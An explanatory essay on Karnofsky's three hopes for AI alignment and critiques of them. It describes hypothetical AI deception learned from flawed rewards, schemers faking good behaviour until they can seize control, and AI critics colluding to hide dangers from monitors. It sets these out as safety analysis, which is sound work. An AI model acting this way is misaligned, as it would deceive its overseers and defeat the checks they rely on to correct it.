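# Digital neuroscience, limited AI, and AI checks and balances: Holden Karnofsky's three hopes for AI alignment, 2022 to 2026

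## Why testing an AI system's behaviour may not show that it is safe

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend, including systems capable enough to resist correction. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that systems built with the methods of the time might deceive their developers and eventually take control of the world from humanity. He thought the outcome was uncertain, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of a takeover under 10% or over 90%. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he named three ways people might avoid one: reading what goes on inside AI systems, limiting them enough to be safe, and using them to check one another. All three respond to the difficulty that developers judge an AI system mostly by watching what it does, which may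 not be enough if the system can mislead them.

Karnofsky had ties to the organisations whose work he discussed. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, makes grants. He shared the post of chief executive with Alexander Berger until July 2023, when Karnofsky (2023), in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, announced that Berger would lead alone. In footnotes to his essays he disclosed that his wife Daniela was president and co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company with prominent researchers in the field behind his first hope. He also sat on the board of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose report on telling honest AI systems from deceptive ones he counted toward the same hope. (He later joined Anthropic himself, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin notes that the marriage gives him a big financial stake in the company.)

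In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) coined the term "nearcasting" for his approach, which is to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Transformative AI here means AI that could automate scientific and technological work and greatly speed it up. He modelled the term on "nowcasting", such as estimating who would win an election held today. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight, but nearcasting has the advantage of being concrete, because the author has to assume particular training methods and a particular kind of company.

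In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumed that developers would race ahead without any specific countermeasures. His claim that disaster was likely by default, meaning more likely than not, holds only under that assumption. The three hopes are about what happens when developers do take countermeasures.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The network is a long chain of arithmetic. Software cuts the input into small pieces and turns each piece into numbers, and the numbers then pass through many layers. In the simplest kind of layer the computation is

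$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W$ and $b$ are stored numbers, $f$ is a simple fixed function, and $h$ is the list that goes on to the next layer. Real language models have more elaborate layers, but the same distinction runs through them. The stored numbers are the network's weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers in $h$ are its activations: what the network computes inside itself while it processes a given input. They change with every prompt. At the far end come probabilities for the next piece of text.

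Developers start with random weights, so the network's first predictions are useless. In pretraining, they have it predict each next piece of a huge amount of text from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would have made the actual continuation more probable, and makes that change. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the text itself. The trained network can continue almost any kind of text, including text that is false or hostile.

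Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model produces an answer or carries out a task, and a person, a second model trained to imitate people's judgments, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests scores the attempt. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) assumes that developers would build generally capable systems this way, with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Karnofsky calls the whole approach, more loosely, "black-box trial-and-error".

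A neural network is a black box in the sense that developers can print out every weight and activation but can't interpret them. Nobody wrote rules into the network, so there are none to look up. Karnofsky gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. Someone who wants to know why it made a move will find no line of code about controlling the centre of the board, only a vast set of numbers giving the strengths of connections. As of 2022, he wrote, researchers could decode parts of networks, or the whole of very small and deliberately simplified ones.

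Good performance also doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, gives the example of a developer who trains a network on pictures of red objects that all have the same shape, each labelled a "thneeb". The developer means the word to refer to the shape. But a network that has learned "red" makes no mistakes on the training pictures, so training does not correct it, and Cotra reports that such networks usually do go by colour. The developer would discover the error only by thinking to test the network on a picture that separates colour from shape, such as an object of the same shape in another colour.

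### Aims, and how mistaken rewards can train deception

Karnofsky chose the word "aim" to avoid suggesting that machines have human feelings. In his sense, an AI system has an aim when it makes calculations, choices and plans to reach a particular state of the world. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue didn't want anything, but it aimed for checkmate in that it considered possible moves, worked out where each might lead, and favoured those that fitted a plan ending in checkmate.

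Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine an AI assistant with a web browser, some access to a bank account, and the instruction to buy a great television at a great price. A chess program can only move pieces, but this assistant could write emails, haggle, run code or exploit a security hole in a shop's website. It could also lie to a seller, which might lower the price. It will do so, without malice, if deception serves its aim and nothing in training has discouraged it.

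Training may even encourage it. Karnofsky's argument runs as follows. A person asks a system questions and rewards the answers that seem good. Sooner or later the person asks about something on which they are mistaken. (His own example is an essay he had written on gender relations before agriculture, which he supposes for the sake of argument to be wrong.) The system gives the true answer, the annoyed author marks it down, the system then gives the answer he already believed, and he marks that up. Now compare two rules that the system might learn:

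- Answer honestly and accurately.
- Work out what the judge believes, and give the answer the judge will think correct.

Suppose the judge is wrong about 3 questions in every 100. An AI that follows the honest rule gets 97 good marks, and one that follows the judge-pleasing rule gets 100. Both rules give the same answers to the 97 questions the judge gets right, so those answers can't show which rule the AI is following. On the other 3, the AI gets a good mark only if it gives the judge's wrong answer.

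An obvious objection is that honesty is simpler than modelling a judge's psychology, so training seems unlikely to find the more complicated rule for the sake of three marks. Karnofsky has two answers. First, honesty is less simple when questions involve judgment and values, and what people actually want from a system (roughly, what they would approve of if they knew everything it knew) may be harder to learn than what they reward. Second, a capable enough system would learn the complicated rule to gain the extra marks, as employees learn what impresses their manager. He acknowledges that the second answer assumes a very capable system. Whether training actually produces a system that aims to please its judges is an empirical question. Cotra reports that optimists about alignment expect that rewarding honest answers where people can check them will most likely produce a model that is honest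 elsewhere too.

Audits don't obviously fix the problem. A developer might send one answer in a hundred to a panel for closer review and punish whatever the panel catches. Deception would then have to be good enough to fool the panel, but any answer that did so would still be rewarded. Karnofsky could cite one modest real case, in which a robot trained to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it were grasping.

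Karnofsky also argues, by analogy with evolution, that AI systems will acquire aims nobody intended. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans pursue status, power and pleasure, and invented contraception. Similarly, a developer who rewards useful technology might get a system that aims for something correlated with producing it, such as resources or the digital record of a human's approval. Staying switched on and gaining power would help a system achieve almost any ambitious aim. Karnofsky found the step from an unintended aim to a bid for control less convincing than the rest of his argument, and said that more detailed treatments were also inconclusive.

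### The Lance Armstrong problem

A car's crash test is a fairly good guide to how it will perform in a real crash. Karnofsky wished AI safety research worked like this, and his Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains why he thought it might not.

Developers might catch a system cheating, for example by falsifying measurements of loading time when asked to make a website run faster. If they change the training, test again, and find fewer incidents, Karnofsky sees three possible explanations. The system may have become less deceptive. It may have become better at deception, so that the developers miss more of it. Or it may have become better at judging when it would get caught, and now deceives only when it wouldn't. The record of incidents would look the same in each case. He named the problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and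 seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals were caught doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career and had run an exceptionally sophisticated operation to hide it.

A line of probability shows how far the point reaches. When a system passes a test, the odds that it is safe rather than deceptive become

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{deceptive})} \times \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{deceptive})}$$

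A clumsy deceiver often fails the test, so the first fraction on the right is large and a pass is good evidence that the system is safe. If a deceiver is skilled enough to pass about as often as a safe system does, the fraction falls to about 1 and a pass barely changes the odds. This is no reason to think that any particular system is deceptive, because the prior odds have to come from somewhere else, such as the argument about mistaken rewards. But it does mean that the same test result becomes weaker evidence of safety as systems become more capable.

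Karnofsky allowed that the third possibility, a system that deceives only when it can do so without getting caught, could be useful. If developers could audit real use widely enough to usually detect deception, such a system would behave well most of the time.

People who think well of today's models can still have this worry. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay, is quite positive about how well aligned current models are. It puts misbehaviour that developers can readily detect and train away at the trivial end of a scale of difficulty. The remaining worry is misbehaviour that never turns up in a test.

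### The King Lear problem

A system might also pass every test because it really does behave well while people are in charge. In Shakespeare's play, King Lear asks his daughters how much they love him before he gives up his throne and divides his land among them. The two who flatter him receive the kingdom. Once he has given them his power, they show their contempt for him.

Developers are in Lear's position while they test a system and decide whether to modify it, shut it down or release it. A system with almost any ambitious aim could calculate that behaving well at this stage is the best way to be released unmodified. Later there might be many such systems at work across the economy, with a real opportunity to take control, and the same aim would then give the system reason to behave differently. Machine-learning researchers call a systematic difference between the situations in training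 and those in use a "distributional shift", and they already find such shifts hard to handle. Karnofsky thought this might be the most inconvenient one possible, since the behaviour would change precisely because people had lost the power to correct it.

The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a simple mechanical example of this problem. The company had programmed engines to run their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and working out how the hidden device operated. Neither method carries over easily to AI. It would be irresponsible to give an AI system a real chance to disempower humanity in order to see what it does, and nobody could read a neural network the way an engineer reads engine software.

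Karnofsky mentioned two lines of research that might help. Developers could simulate opportunities to seize power and penalise a system for taking them, though a system that recognised the simulation might decline them. Developers could also work on the Armstrong problem. If they could reliably tell when a system was deceiving them, they could ask it whether it, or some other system, would disempower humans given the chance, and believe the answer.

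Karnofsky also described two problems of timing. The systems of 2022 were too weak to show much of the deception that researchers wanted to study, though he expected this to be temporary. Future systems might exceed human abilities by so much that methods proven on human-like systems would stop working.

### The eight-year-old heir

Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, had already illustrated most of this with a story. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and act as a parent, based on interviews and work trials that the child designs, without résumés or references. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run or satisfies the letter of an instruction. Others are schemers, who want the money and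 power for their own purposes.

The child could ask each applicant to explain a strategy, but can't tell a good strategy from one that sounds good. Hiring the applicant whose decisions are most like the child's would be worse, because a company run on an eight-year-old's decisions will fail. A schemer can also fake the resemblance. A long trial in the job shows which applicant made the child happiest or put the most dollars in the account. A sycophant can do well on those measures by making bad investments that look good, and a schemer can do well by waiting until later to pursue their own goals.

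In the analogy, the child is the developer and the hiring process is training. A sycophant is a model whose goal is human approval, such as a financial adviser that steers customers into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns please them. Cotra's schemer takes longer to develop. Early in training, a model that designs drugs does better when it understands more chemistry and physics, so that understanding becomes its goal. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is a model in training and that its developers wanted something else. They would retrain it if it pursued its own goal openly, so it designs drugs as a saint would until they can no longer control it.

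Cotra reports a weakness in the analogy, which optimists consider too human. Applicants arrive with their motives already formed, whereas a developer shapes the model and might end up with something closer to a tool or a bundle of habits that makes no long-term plans. Pessimists reply that long-term planning is a natural way to do well at complex tasks, so training will tend to select for it. The analogy can't settle that dispute, but it does show why an overseer who understands less than the candidates needs evidence beyond the interview, or a way to make a bad hire less dangerous.

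Each of Karnofsky's three hopes changes the child's position. Digital neuroscience, his name for reading and perhaps editing a system's internal workings, would let the child read applicants' minds to see what they intend. With limited AI, the child would hire someone who can run the company but whose authority or knowledge is too narrow to do great harm. With AI checks and balances, the applicants would evaluate and criticise one another, and the child would need to verify only basic facts.

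## 2022: the three hopes, what each assumes and which research it rests on

Karnofsky wrote up the three hopes twice in 2022. The December post on Cold Takes is for general readers. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, published on 29 August, is longer and written for people already working on the problem. It asks what an AI company should do if it is about to build transformative AI with the methods available in 2022. Karnofsky drew heavily on conversations with Cotra and two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman.

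The company is imaginary, and its name, Magma, comes from Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year by pretraining a model and then rewarding it for whatever human judges approve of across a wide range of tasks. They also have six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable, and Karnofsky asks how they should use that time.

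Karnofsky describes two risks of catastrophe for Magma: it could deploy a system with the wrong aims (action risk), or it could hold back and a less careful company could then deploy one (inaction risk). Magma can't remove inaction risk just by being careful itself, so it wants AI systems that are both powerful and fairly safe. These systems could patch security holes before a hostile system used them, do alignment research for Magma to share with competitors, or help build demonstrations of danger that persuade everyone to slow down.

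Ideally, Magma's systems would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what the systems were doing. But people don't know what that is, so no judge can accurately reward a system for pursuing it. Karnofsky therefore adds properties that might be easier to train. An honest system gives non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions, a corrigible one lets people alter it or shut it down, and a legible one helps people understand its reasoning. If asked for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as today's best, a legible system would teach engineers enough to build the panel themselves, while an illegible one might hand over factory instructions and point to its record of being right.

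Honesty alone would rule out many disasters, because people could ask the AI whether a plan would leave a particular person safe, unmanipulated and happy with the result. But Magma can reward only what looks honest, corrigible or legible to its best supervisors. Karnofsky thinks the three hopes could help Magma tell whether an AI has these qualities or only appears to.

### Digital neuroscience

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes four ways this research could turn out:

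- Failure: networks keep getting bigger and harder to make sense of, and studying them stays about as hard as human neuroscience. Nobody has a lie detector for AI.
- Basic mind-reading: researchers can tell whether a system is deceiving them, for instance because its internal representation of the world contradicts its statements, or whether it has some strange aim they didn't intend.
- Advanced mind-reading: researchers understand a system's reasoning in detail, can see how an unintended aim came about, and make small adjustments until they can verify that no such aim or deception remains.
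- Mind-writing, or "digital neurosurgery": researchers alter the network directly instead of relying on more trial and error.

Karnofsky put the chance of basic mind-reading at about 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away. Given several decades, he expected researchers to achieve at least that. He thought the more ambitious outcomes were less likely but "definitely possible". These are guesses about a young field, not the output of a model, and they are hard to score because the target is loosely defined. For example, researchers might learn to detect lies but not aims.

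Even basic mind-reading would give Magma early warning of trouble, or early evidence that there was none. Magma could then adjust its caution, even if it could not fix the problems it found. Karnofsky had in mind research on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, and much of the work on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center's search for a way to make a model report the information it holds.

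The August text is more specific about how Magma should use a tool that can examine a system's internal state and show whether the system is being honest. If Magma rewarded honest-looking states during training, it might produce systems whose internals merely look honest. It could instead keep the tool for testing. Karnofsky argues that if nobody has ever penalised a system for its internals, decoding them should by default reveal any problems that exist, unless the system is so capable that it anticipates the test and rearranges its internals in advance.

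The reasoning about concealment is sound. Ordinary training selects for outputs that please a judge, so it can make a deceptive system better at producing them, but it puts no comparable pressure on the system to hide the deception from someone reading its activations. Such a system can therefore become more likely to pass a behavioural test while remaining unlikely to pass an internal one. However, internals that nobody has trained a system to hide may still be too complicated to read, so decoding may not work at all.

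It also stops applying once Magma starts retraining a system until the reading shows no problem. Karnofsky says that Magma should respond to a bad result by concluding that its methods aren't working, looking for fundamental improvements and warning others, which is a lot to ask of a company in a race. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a detailed commentary on which Karnofsky gave feedback, suggests a compromise in which Magma could train against one interpretability tool and hold back a second, chosen so that learning to fool the first helps a system as little as possible in fooling the second.

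Two further assumptions go mostly unstated. The first is that a system's beliefs and aims take some stable internal form that a detector can pick out. The second is that researchers can check whether the detector works, which is difficult when they have no confirmed examples of the kind of deception that worries them most.

### Limited AI

Karnofsky's main example on Cold Takes contrasts two ways of training an AI programmer. A developer could reward it for writing the code a particular human would write in the same situation, or for writing whatever code accomplishes some goal X, including solutions much better than a human could devise. The second task is open-ended, and a system that learns it well may learn to do anything that serves the goal. Imitating a human leaves much less room for ambitious aims or unpredictable methods.

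Process-based training applies a similar idea to plans. Magma asks a system for a plan that looks good to people and rewards it if they approve, regardless of what happens when they carry the plan out. Karnofsky says this "drastically reduces a major source of risk". A system rewarded for results might increase its reward by manipulating anything in the world that affects the measured result, while a system trained this way would have to manipulate something much simpler, a person reading a plan and registering approval.

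In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, one co-author doubts that this makes manipulation much harder. A developer who rewards plans for looking good will get some that look good but aren't, and the reader will be least able to tell on the most advanced tasks. This is a fair point about difficult tasks, but a developer is still better off guarding one channel than all of them. Process-based training therefore needs good judges, as does Karnofsky's third hope.

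He lists several other kinds of limit. A short-sighted ("myopic") system might want more power only over the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well now to get an opportunity next year. A narrow system might help with alignment research without understanding human psychology, and so be unable to manipulate anyone. An unambitious system might have unintended aims that it can satisfy easily, and behave strangely without trying to take over. In the August text he also suggests systems that lack situational awareness, an understanding of what they are and the position they are in.

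All of these depend on the limit lasting through training. If a developer withholds facts about human psychology, the system must not be able to infer them from everything else it learns. A system rewarded only for short-run results must not pick up longer-run aims, and the developer has to know that it hasn't.

Limited systems may also be too weak to be useful, so Karnofsky considers combining them. One AI could slowly weigh hundreds of possibilities for a single line of code, and another could learn to imitate its choices quickly. Others could summarise the analysis or divide up the work. He expects such a team to be much more powerful than any member, but warns that it might also be more dangerous. Short-sighted systems could together carry out a long plan if each hands its work to the next, so a developer would have to test the team as well as its parts. The commentary's co-author is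 sceptical about the gain in power because a lot of thinking rests on intuitions that are hard to break into steps, and doubts that a million chess players rated 1500 could combine to beat one rated 2800.

Karnofsky predicts that unrestricted AI systems will eventually be "more powerful, versatile and ultimately useful", so he hopes that limited ones will be useful enough for long enough. They might do a great deal of alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly and patch security holes, and developers could use the results to make stronger systems safe. But a system that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more capable. The plan works only if leading developers use limited systems for safety work and put off building unrestricted ones. In August he thought it conceivable, but not very likely, that limited AI alone would be enough for Magma.

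### AI checks and balances

Karnofsky's simplest example of the third hope is computer security. Suppose a system with an unintended aim discovers a software weakness. If it can't yet exploit the weakness, it might keep quiet until it has found enough others to use together. Now suppose a developer trains a second system and rewards it only for finding and patching weaknesses. Reporting one earns it more than almost anything else, and a system that reports none scores very poorly. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky then adds several more such systems, each of which needs to find something the others missed. Any of them that holds back a weakness then risks another reporting it first.

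Developers could use the same arrangement to have AI systems critique one another's plans, randomly audit one another's behaviour, and analyse one another's internals. Karnofsky cites an experiment in which a model's critiques of its own answers helped people rate those answers more accurately, along with proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge. He sees an advantage in supervisors that resemble the systems they supervise. Such a supervisor needs only the unusual abilities that let the other system see a chance to deceive that a human would miss, and doesn't have to be smarter than humans in general.

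Before any AI system has earned trust, though, a human has to settle disagreements between systems. If one system accuses another of deception, either could be lying. Sometimes the human can test the accusation objectively. For example, if an auditor claims that a certain input makes a system misbehave, the developer can try the input. In other cases the human has only the arguments to go on, like the eight-year-old listening to one adult accuse another. Settling the dispute correctly then depends on whether truthful systems tend to make more convincing arguments. They may not if the systems exploit human weaknesses or the subject is too hard. Karnofsky adds that if people are overwhelmed by disputes they can't settle, they at least have good evidence that misalignment is a serious problem.

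*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* is more pessimistic about this than Karnofsky is. The original theoretical case for debate assumes that judges reason perfectly, and debates among humans don't reliably favour the truth. Juries get the right answer most of the time, but perhaps only because human witnesses lie less and fear punishment more than a determined AI would. The commentary still allows that debate may suit some important questions, such as whether an AI system's internals show an intention to kill people later.

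Where adjudication is weak, a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how rarely it raises false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 plans are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 of them. If it also flags 10% of the safe plans, Magma gets 1,080 warnings, and one in twelve is real. If it flags only 0.1% of the safe plans, Magma gets about 100 warnings, and 90 are real. Karnofsky calls the second kind of monitor "high-precision" and thinks one or a few of its warnings could be enough to act on, even when nobody can follow the argument. Warnings from less precise monitors are still a reason to investigate, or to be more careful when many come at once.

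### How AI systems might collude

Collusion is Karnofsky's other main worry about checks and balances. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan that would end with humans losing control, and Magma asks several other AI systems to criticise it. One critic notices the danger but stays silent, because it recognises that the AI systems in charge afterwards would reward it for doing so. Weaker critics may notice neither the danger nor the possible reward.

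Karnofsky describes three ways AI systems could cooperate without an open agreement. They might share an aim, so that each counts any other's victory as its own, much as soldiers die for a country. They might communicate in ways that humans don't notice, and trust each other's promises because they can inspect each other's internals. Or they might cooperate without communicating, for example because each reasons that it could be in a simulation run by other AIs to test whether it cooperates. Philosophers call this last kind of arrangement acausal trade, and Karnofsky leaves open whether advanced AI would engage in it.

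Karnofsky thinks collusion and patient deception would both be less likely if AIs had what he calls "indexical" aims, such as personally controlling many paperclips. An AI with that aim gains nothing if a later AI controls the paperclips, whereas an AI that aims for the world to contain many paperclips might accept being shut down if a successor will make them.

His remedy is variety. Magma could make some critics larger than others, let only some of them see a system's internals, and leave random facts out of what each one knows. It could penalise some heavily for false alarms and others for missing a problem that came to light in another way. It could train the same model several times from different random starting weights. The co-authors of *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* would also make critics compete for a fixed reward. If critic $i$ finds $f_i$ flaws,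 its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

so one critic that breaks a pact of silence takes everything. They suggest as well that systems with unrelated goals would be less willing to make sacrifices for each other. A reader disagreed, because such systems can easily agree on actions that suit one and cost the other nothing. On that view it takes directly opposed goals to prevent collusion.

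Critics that differ more will also disagree more, which produces more false alarms and more disputes for humans to settle. Karnofsky still expects some benefit even if the systems collude. AI systems rewarded for finding security holes would probably reveal some real ones, even while coordinating to hide the most important. That is plausible, but Magma couldn't infer much about its safety from the number of holes it had patched.

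He also argues that a small increase in the odds of catching deception could make it much less attractive, and that Magma could use especially large penalties for deception that is hard to detect. The commentary disputes this, and a simple model shows why. Let an honest answer earn 1, an uncaught deceptive answer 2, any answer that Magma flags as deceptive $-N$, and no answer 0. If Magma catches a fraction $p$ of deceptive answers and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest ones, the average rewards are

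$$\text{honest: } (1-f) - fN \qquad\qquad \text{deceptive: } 2(1-p) - pN$$

With $p = 0.5$ and no false alarms, honesty earns more reward on average than deception under any penalty. Suppose Magma believes it catches half of all deceptive answers but really catches 5%. The penalty then has to exceed 18. If Magma also flags 4% of honest answers, the penalty has to exceed 94, but above 24 a system does better by refusing to answer than by answering honestly, so no penalty works. If it flags only 1% of honest answers, any penalty between about 23 and 99 works. A small chance of detection can therefore deter deception, but only if false alarms are rarer still and Magma knows roughly how good its detectors are. The system also has to care about the reward, which training doesn't guarantee.

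A system might even cooperate with future AI systems by behaving well in a test so that people will trust its successors. Karnofsky proposes a test that offers the system something now. Magma puts the system in a virtual world that it could seize, commits to spending $10 million running that world, and promises to shut everything down afterwards whatever the system does. Taking over brings no punishment, so a system that wants power should do it, which would warn Magma. One of the commentary's co-authors doubts that the test would fool very advanced AI, but expects this problem to arise only late.

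### How the hopes depend on one another

The table sets out what each hope most needs to be true, the research behind it, and a claim that later evidence can test.

| Hope | Central assumption | Research agenda in 2022 | Checkable claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital neuroscience | Deception and unintended aims leave internal traces that people can learn to read | Mechanistic interpretability; eliciting latent knowledge | If nobody has penalised a system for its internals, decoding them should reveal its problems |
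| Limited AI | Restricted systems can do enough safety work before developers build unrestricted ones | Process-based training; short-sighted and narrow systems | Unrestricted systems will eventually be more powerful and useful |
| AI checks and balances | People can adjudicate enough disputes, and AI systems don't collude too well | Debate; AI-written critiques; AI-assisted audits | AI systems rewarded for finding problems will reveal some real ones even if they collude |

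Evidence for the claim about limited AI weakens that hope, unlike evidence for the other two claims. If unrestricted systems turn out to be more useful, developers have a stronger reason to abandon the limits.

The hopes also support one another. If researchers can read internals, AI auditors can base their arguments on what a system computes instead of guessing from its behaviour. Karnofsky expected that no progress on reading internals would weaken almost every other measure Magma might take. Limited systems make good critics, since a short-sighted one has little to gain from a promise of later favours, and a narrow one could specialise in decoding larger networks. AI critics could speed up that decoding and help human judges give the accurate rewards that process-based training depends on.

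The three hopes aren't independent, because the same problem can undermine more than one of them. Judges whom an AI can easily fool undermine both process-based training and adjudication, and an incautious developer undermines all three. If each hope had a 50% chance of working and they were independent, at least one would work seven times out of eight, but shared failures make the chance lower. Getting started is also a problem, because humans have to decide whether to trust the first AI supervisor without an already trusted one to help them.

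### "Too weird, too fast"

At the end of the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky describes his general fear that AI systems will become too strange and too powerful before anyone can adapt. They might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless. They might understand people so well that merely letting one send emails gives it great power, which would make many limits useless. They might manipulate their own internals, or reason with concepts that no human could grasp in centuries of study (he calls one "glooble"). Methods that had worked on human-like systems could then fail unnoticed, while the systems still appeared honest and helpful.

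This could happen because AI improves in one sudden jump, or because developers keep making gradual improvements until the old methods stop working. Karnofsky thinks the most likely cause is that people choose to move too fast, racing one another while AI speeds up the research.

In August he gave an argument on the other side. A company that discovers a way to build vastly superhuman AI overnight can probably run the same method with much less computing power and get a system only slightly stronger than the ones it already trusts. It could use that system to supervise the next, and so on. Karnofsky found this plausible and didn't know the counter-argument, but he noted that each round adds a risk of losing the balance between systems and supervisors. If each round has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 20 rounds goes wrong is about 33%. He therefore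 hoped that AI systems would at some point help to create "decisively" aligned successors, which would be safe without anyone having to hold them in check.

For these reasons, Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. There were only a few leading companies, and he saw a solid hope that all of them would invest heavily in safety and accept long delays, but a single careless company might be enough to leave everyone in a very bad position. His range is so wide that hardly any evidence could contradict it, but he used it to support only the modest conclusion that taking the risk more seriously would probably reduce the risk.

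The commentary *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives two estimates of Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, 25% from one co-author and 56% from the other. They expect that a few months of full-time thought could move the first estimate to anywhere from 10% to 50% and the second to anywhere from 42% to 78%. Both estimates assume that Magma is a fairly careful company with at least six months to prepare.

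### Whether humanity could get lucky

In early 2023 Karnofsky considered a worse case, in which the field of AI safety doesn't grow or make any surprising discoveries. He still gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. His argument has two stages. First, somebody has to make AI of roughly human ability safe, which might be easy. The most capable models of the time had gone through a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. They had probably absorbed human concepts such as doing what a supervisor is hoping for, and had rarely been in a position to be rewarded for deception. He guessed that the situation would get worse as developers used more outcome-based training.

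Karnofsky proposes less demanding versions of the three hopes here, which could be enough to get started. A company might train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, and use randomised checks to penalise bad arguments. It might also train systems on their internal states. Karnofsky had warned against this in August, but AI of roughly human ability may not be able to disguise its own internals.

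In the second stage, safe AI systems have to stop dangerous ones from taking over. Karnofsky imagined that the safe systems might find an alignment method that takes few resources and works on stronger systems, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or get so good at patching software that defenders have an advantage over attackers. He expected society to handle this like "a dumpster fire", but thought it might still avoid disaster, just as someone whose bed net is full of holes doesn't necessarily get malaria.

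He responded to three reasons for thinking this hopeless: AI might outgrow its supervisors very quickly, human-level ability might inevitably bring ambitious and misaligned aims, and a few dangerous systems might be able to defeat many safe ones. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely. This is limited reassurance, because if the three were independent and each 30% likely, the chance of avoiding all of them would be only 34%.

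### Objections that more theory has to come first

*Response to Holden's alignment plan*, from December 2022, objects that humans have already tried rough counterparts of Karnofsky's three hopes on themselves. Employers try to learn what motivates a person, keep people out of jobs they might abuse, and set up departments to review one another's decisions. The essay argues that the institutions built this way are, taken together, raising the risk of destroying humanity. It concludes that people need a theory of trustworthiness before they build AI systems, or groups of them, along the same lines.

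The comparison with institutions is useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Total risk might have risen further without checks and balances, so its rise doesn't show that they failed to reduce it. Human employees also differ from AIs in ways that matter. An employer can't examine an employee's brain activity during a suspected lie, or hire five copies of the same person and withhold a different fact from each. The essay does establish that a group of partly untrustworthy members doesn't become trustworthy just because they watch one another.

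Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has a more fundamental objection. He and Karnofsky had already argued at length over whether human-level AI would inevitably develop ambitious aims of its own. Karnofsky said he could imagine becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view after much more thought, but that few people were in a position to be certain of it. Later in 2023 Soares gave three reasons for thinking that the prospects for aligning AI smarter than humans are dim without a mature science of artificial minds.

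Soares thinks that learning enough about a network to aim it also reveals how to make it more capable, and probably does so before anyone can aim it. He thinks the same is true of AI systems that help with research. Karnofsky acknowledged this danger for limited AI, but Soares expects the harm to come before the benefit.

Without such a science, regulators also can't tell real solutions from fake ones. He expects them to hear, among other claims, a company's assurance that if any of its AI systems betrays it, another will report the betrayal. That company would be relying on checks and balances, and regulators would have to settle disputes between companies as well as disputes between AI systems.

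Finally, any theory has to work on the first attempt that matters. Letting someone play dictator of a town is a poor test of how he would treat a country once he commanded its army. Newton's physics made very accurate predictions but would still fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

Karnofsky accepts much of the last point, since it is close to his own King Lear problem. The main disagreement is over whether trial and error can produce the missing understanding in time. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* takes a middle position and compares alignment to the Wright brothers' work on controlled flight. The brothers built a wind tunnel to get better data, flew each new glider as a kite before anyone rode in it, and came to understand control partly through those experiments. The paper suggests that Magma's experiments might also lead to a theory,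 and that Magma should design them with that in mind. A glider flown as a kite meets the same air as one carrying a pilot, but Soares doubts that any test of an AI system will be as close to the situation in which the system could actually take control.

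## Digital neuroscience up to 2024: circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders

Much of the research behind Karnofsky's first hope began with networks that recognise objects in photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a vision network called InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. A neuron is one number in the list of activations that a layer computes, and it "fires" when that number is high.

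They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of features, such as "curve" or "floppy ear", and that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted mix of its neurons. The second was that weights join features into circuits, which carry out small algorithms that people can read. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

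One of their most thoroughly tested examples is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges, each to curves at a different angle. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite such a neuron as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron stopped firing and the one for the next angle started. They also examined the weights that connect an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects matching edges all along that curve. They then set all the weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

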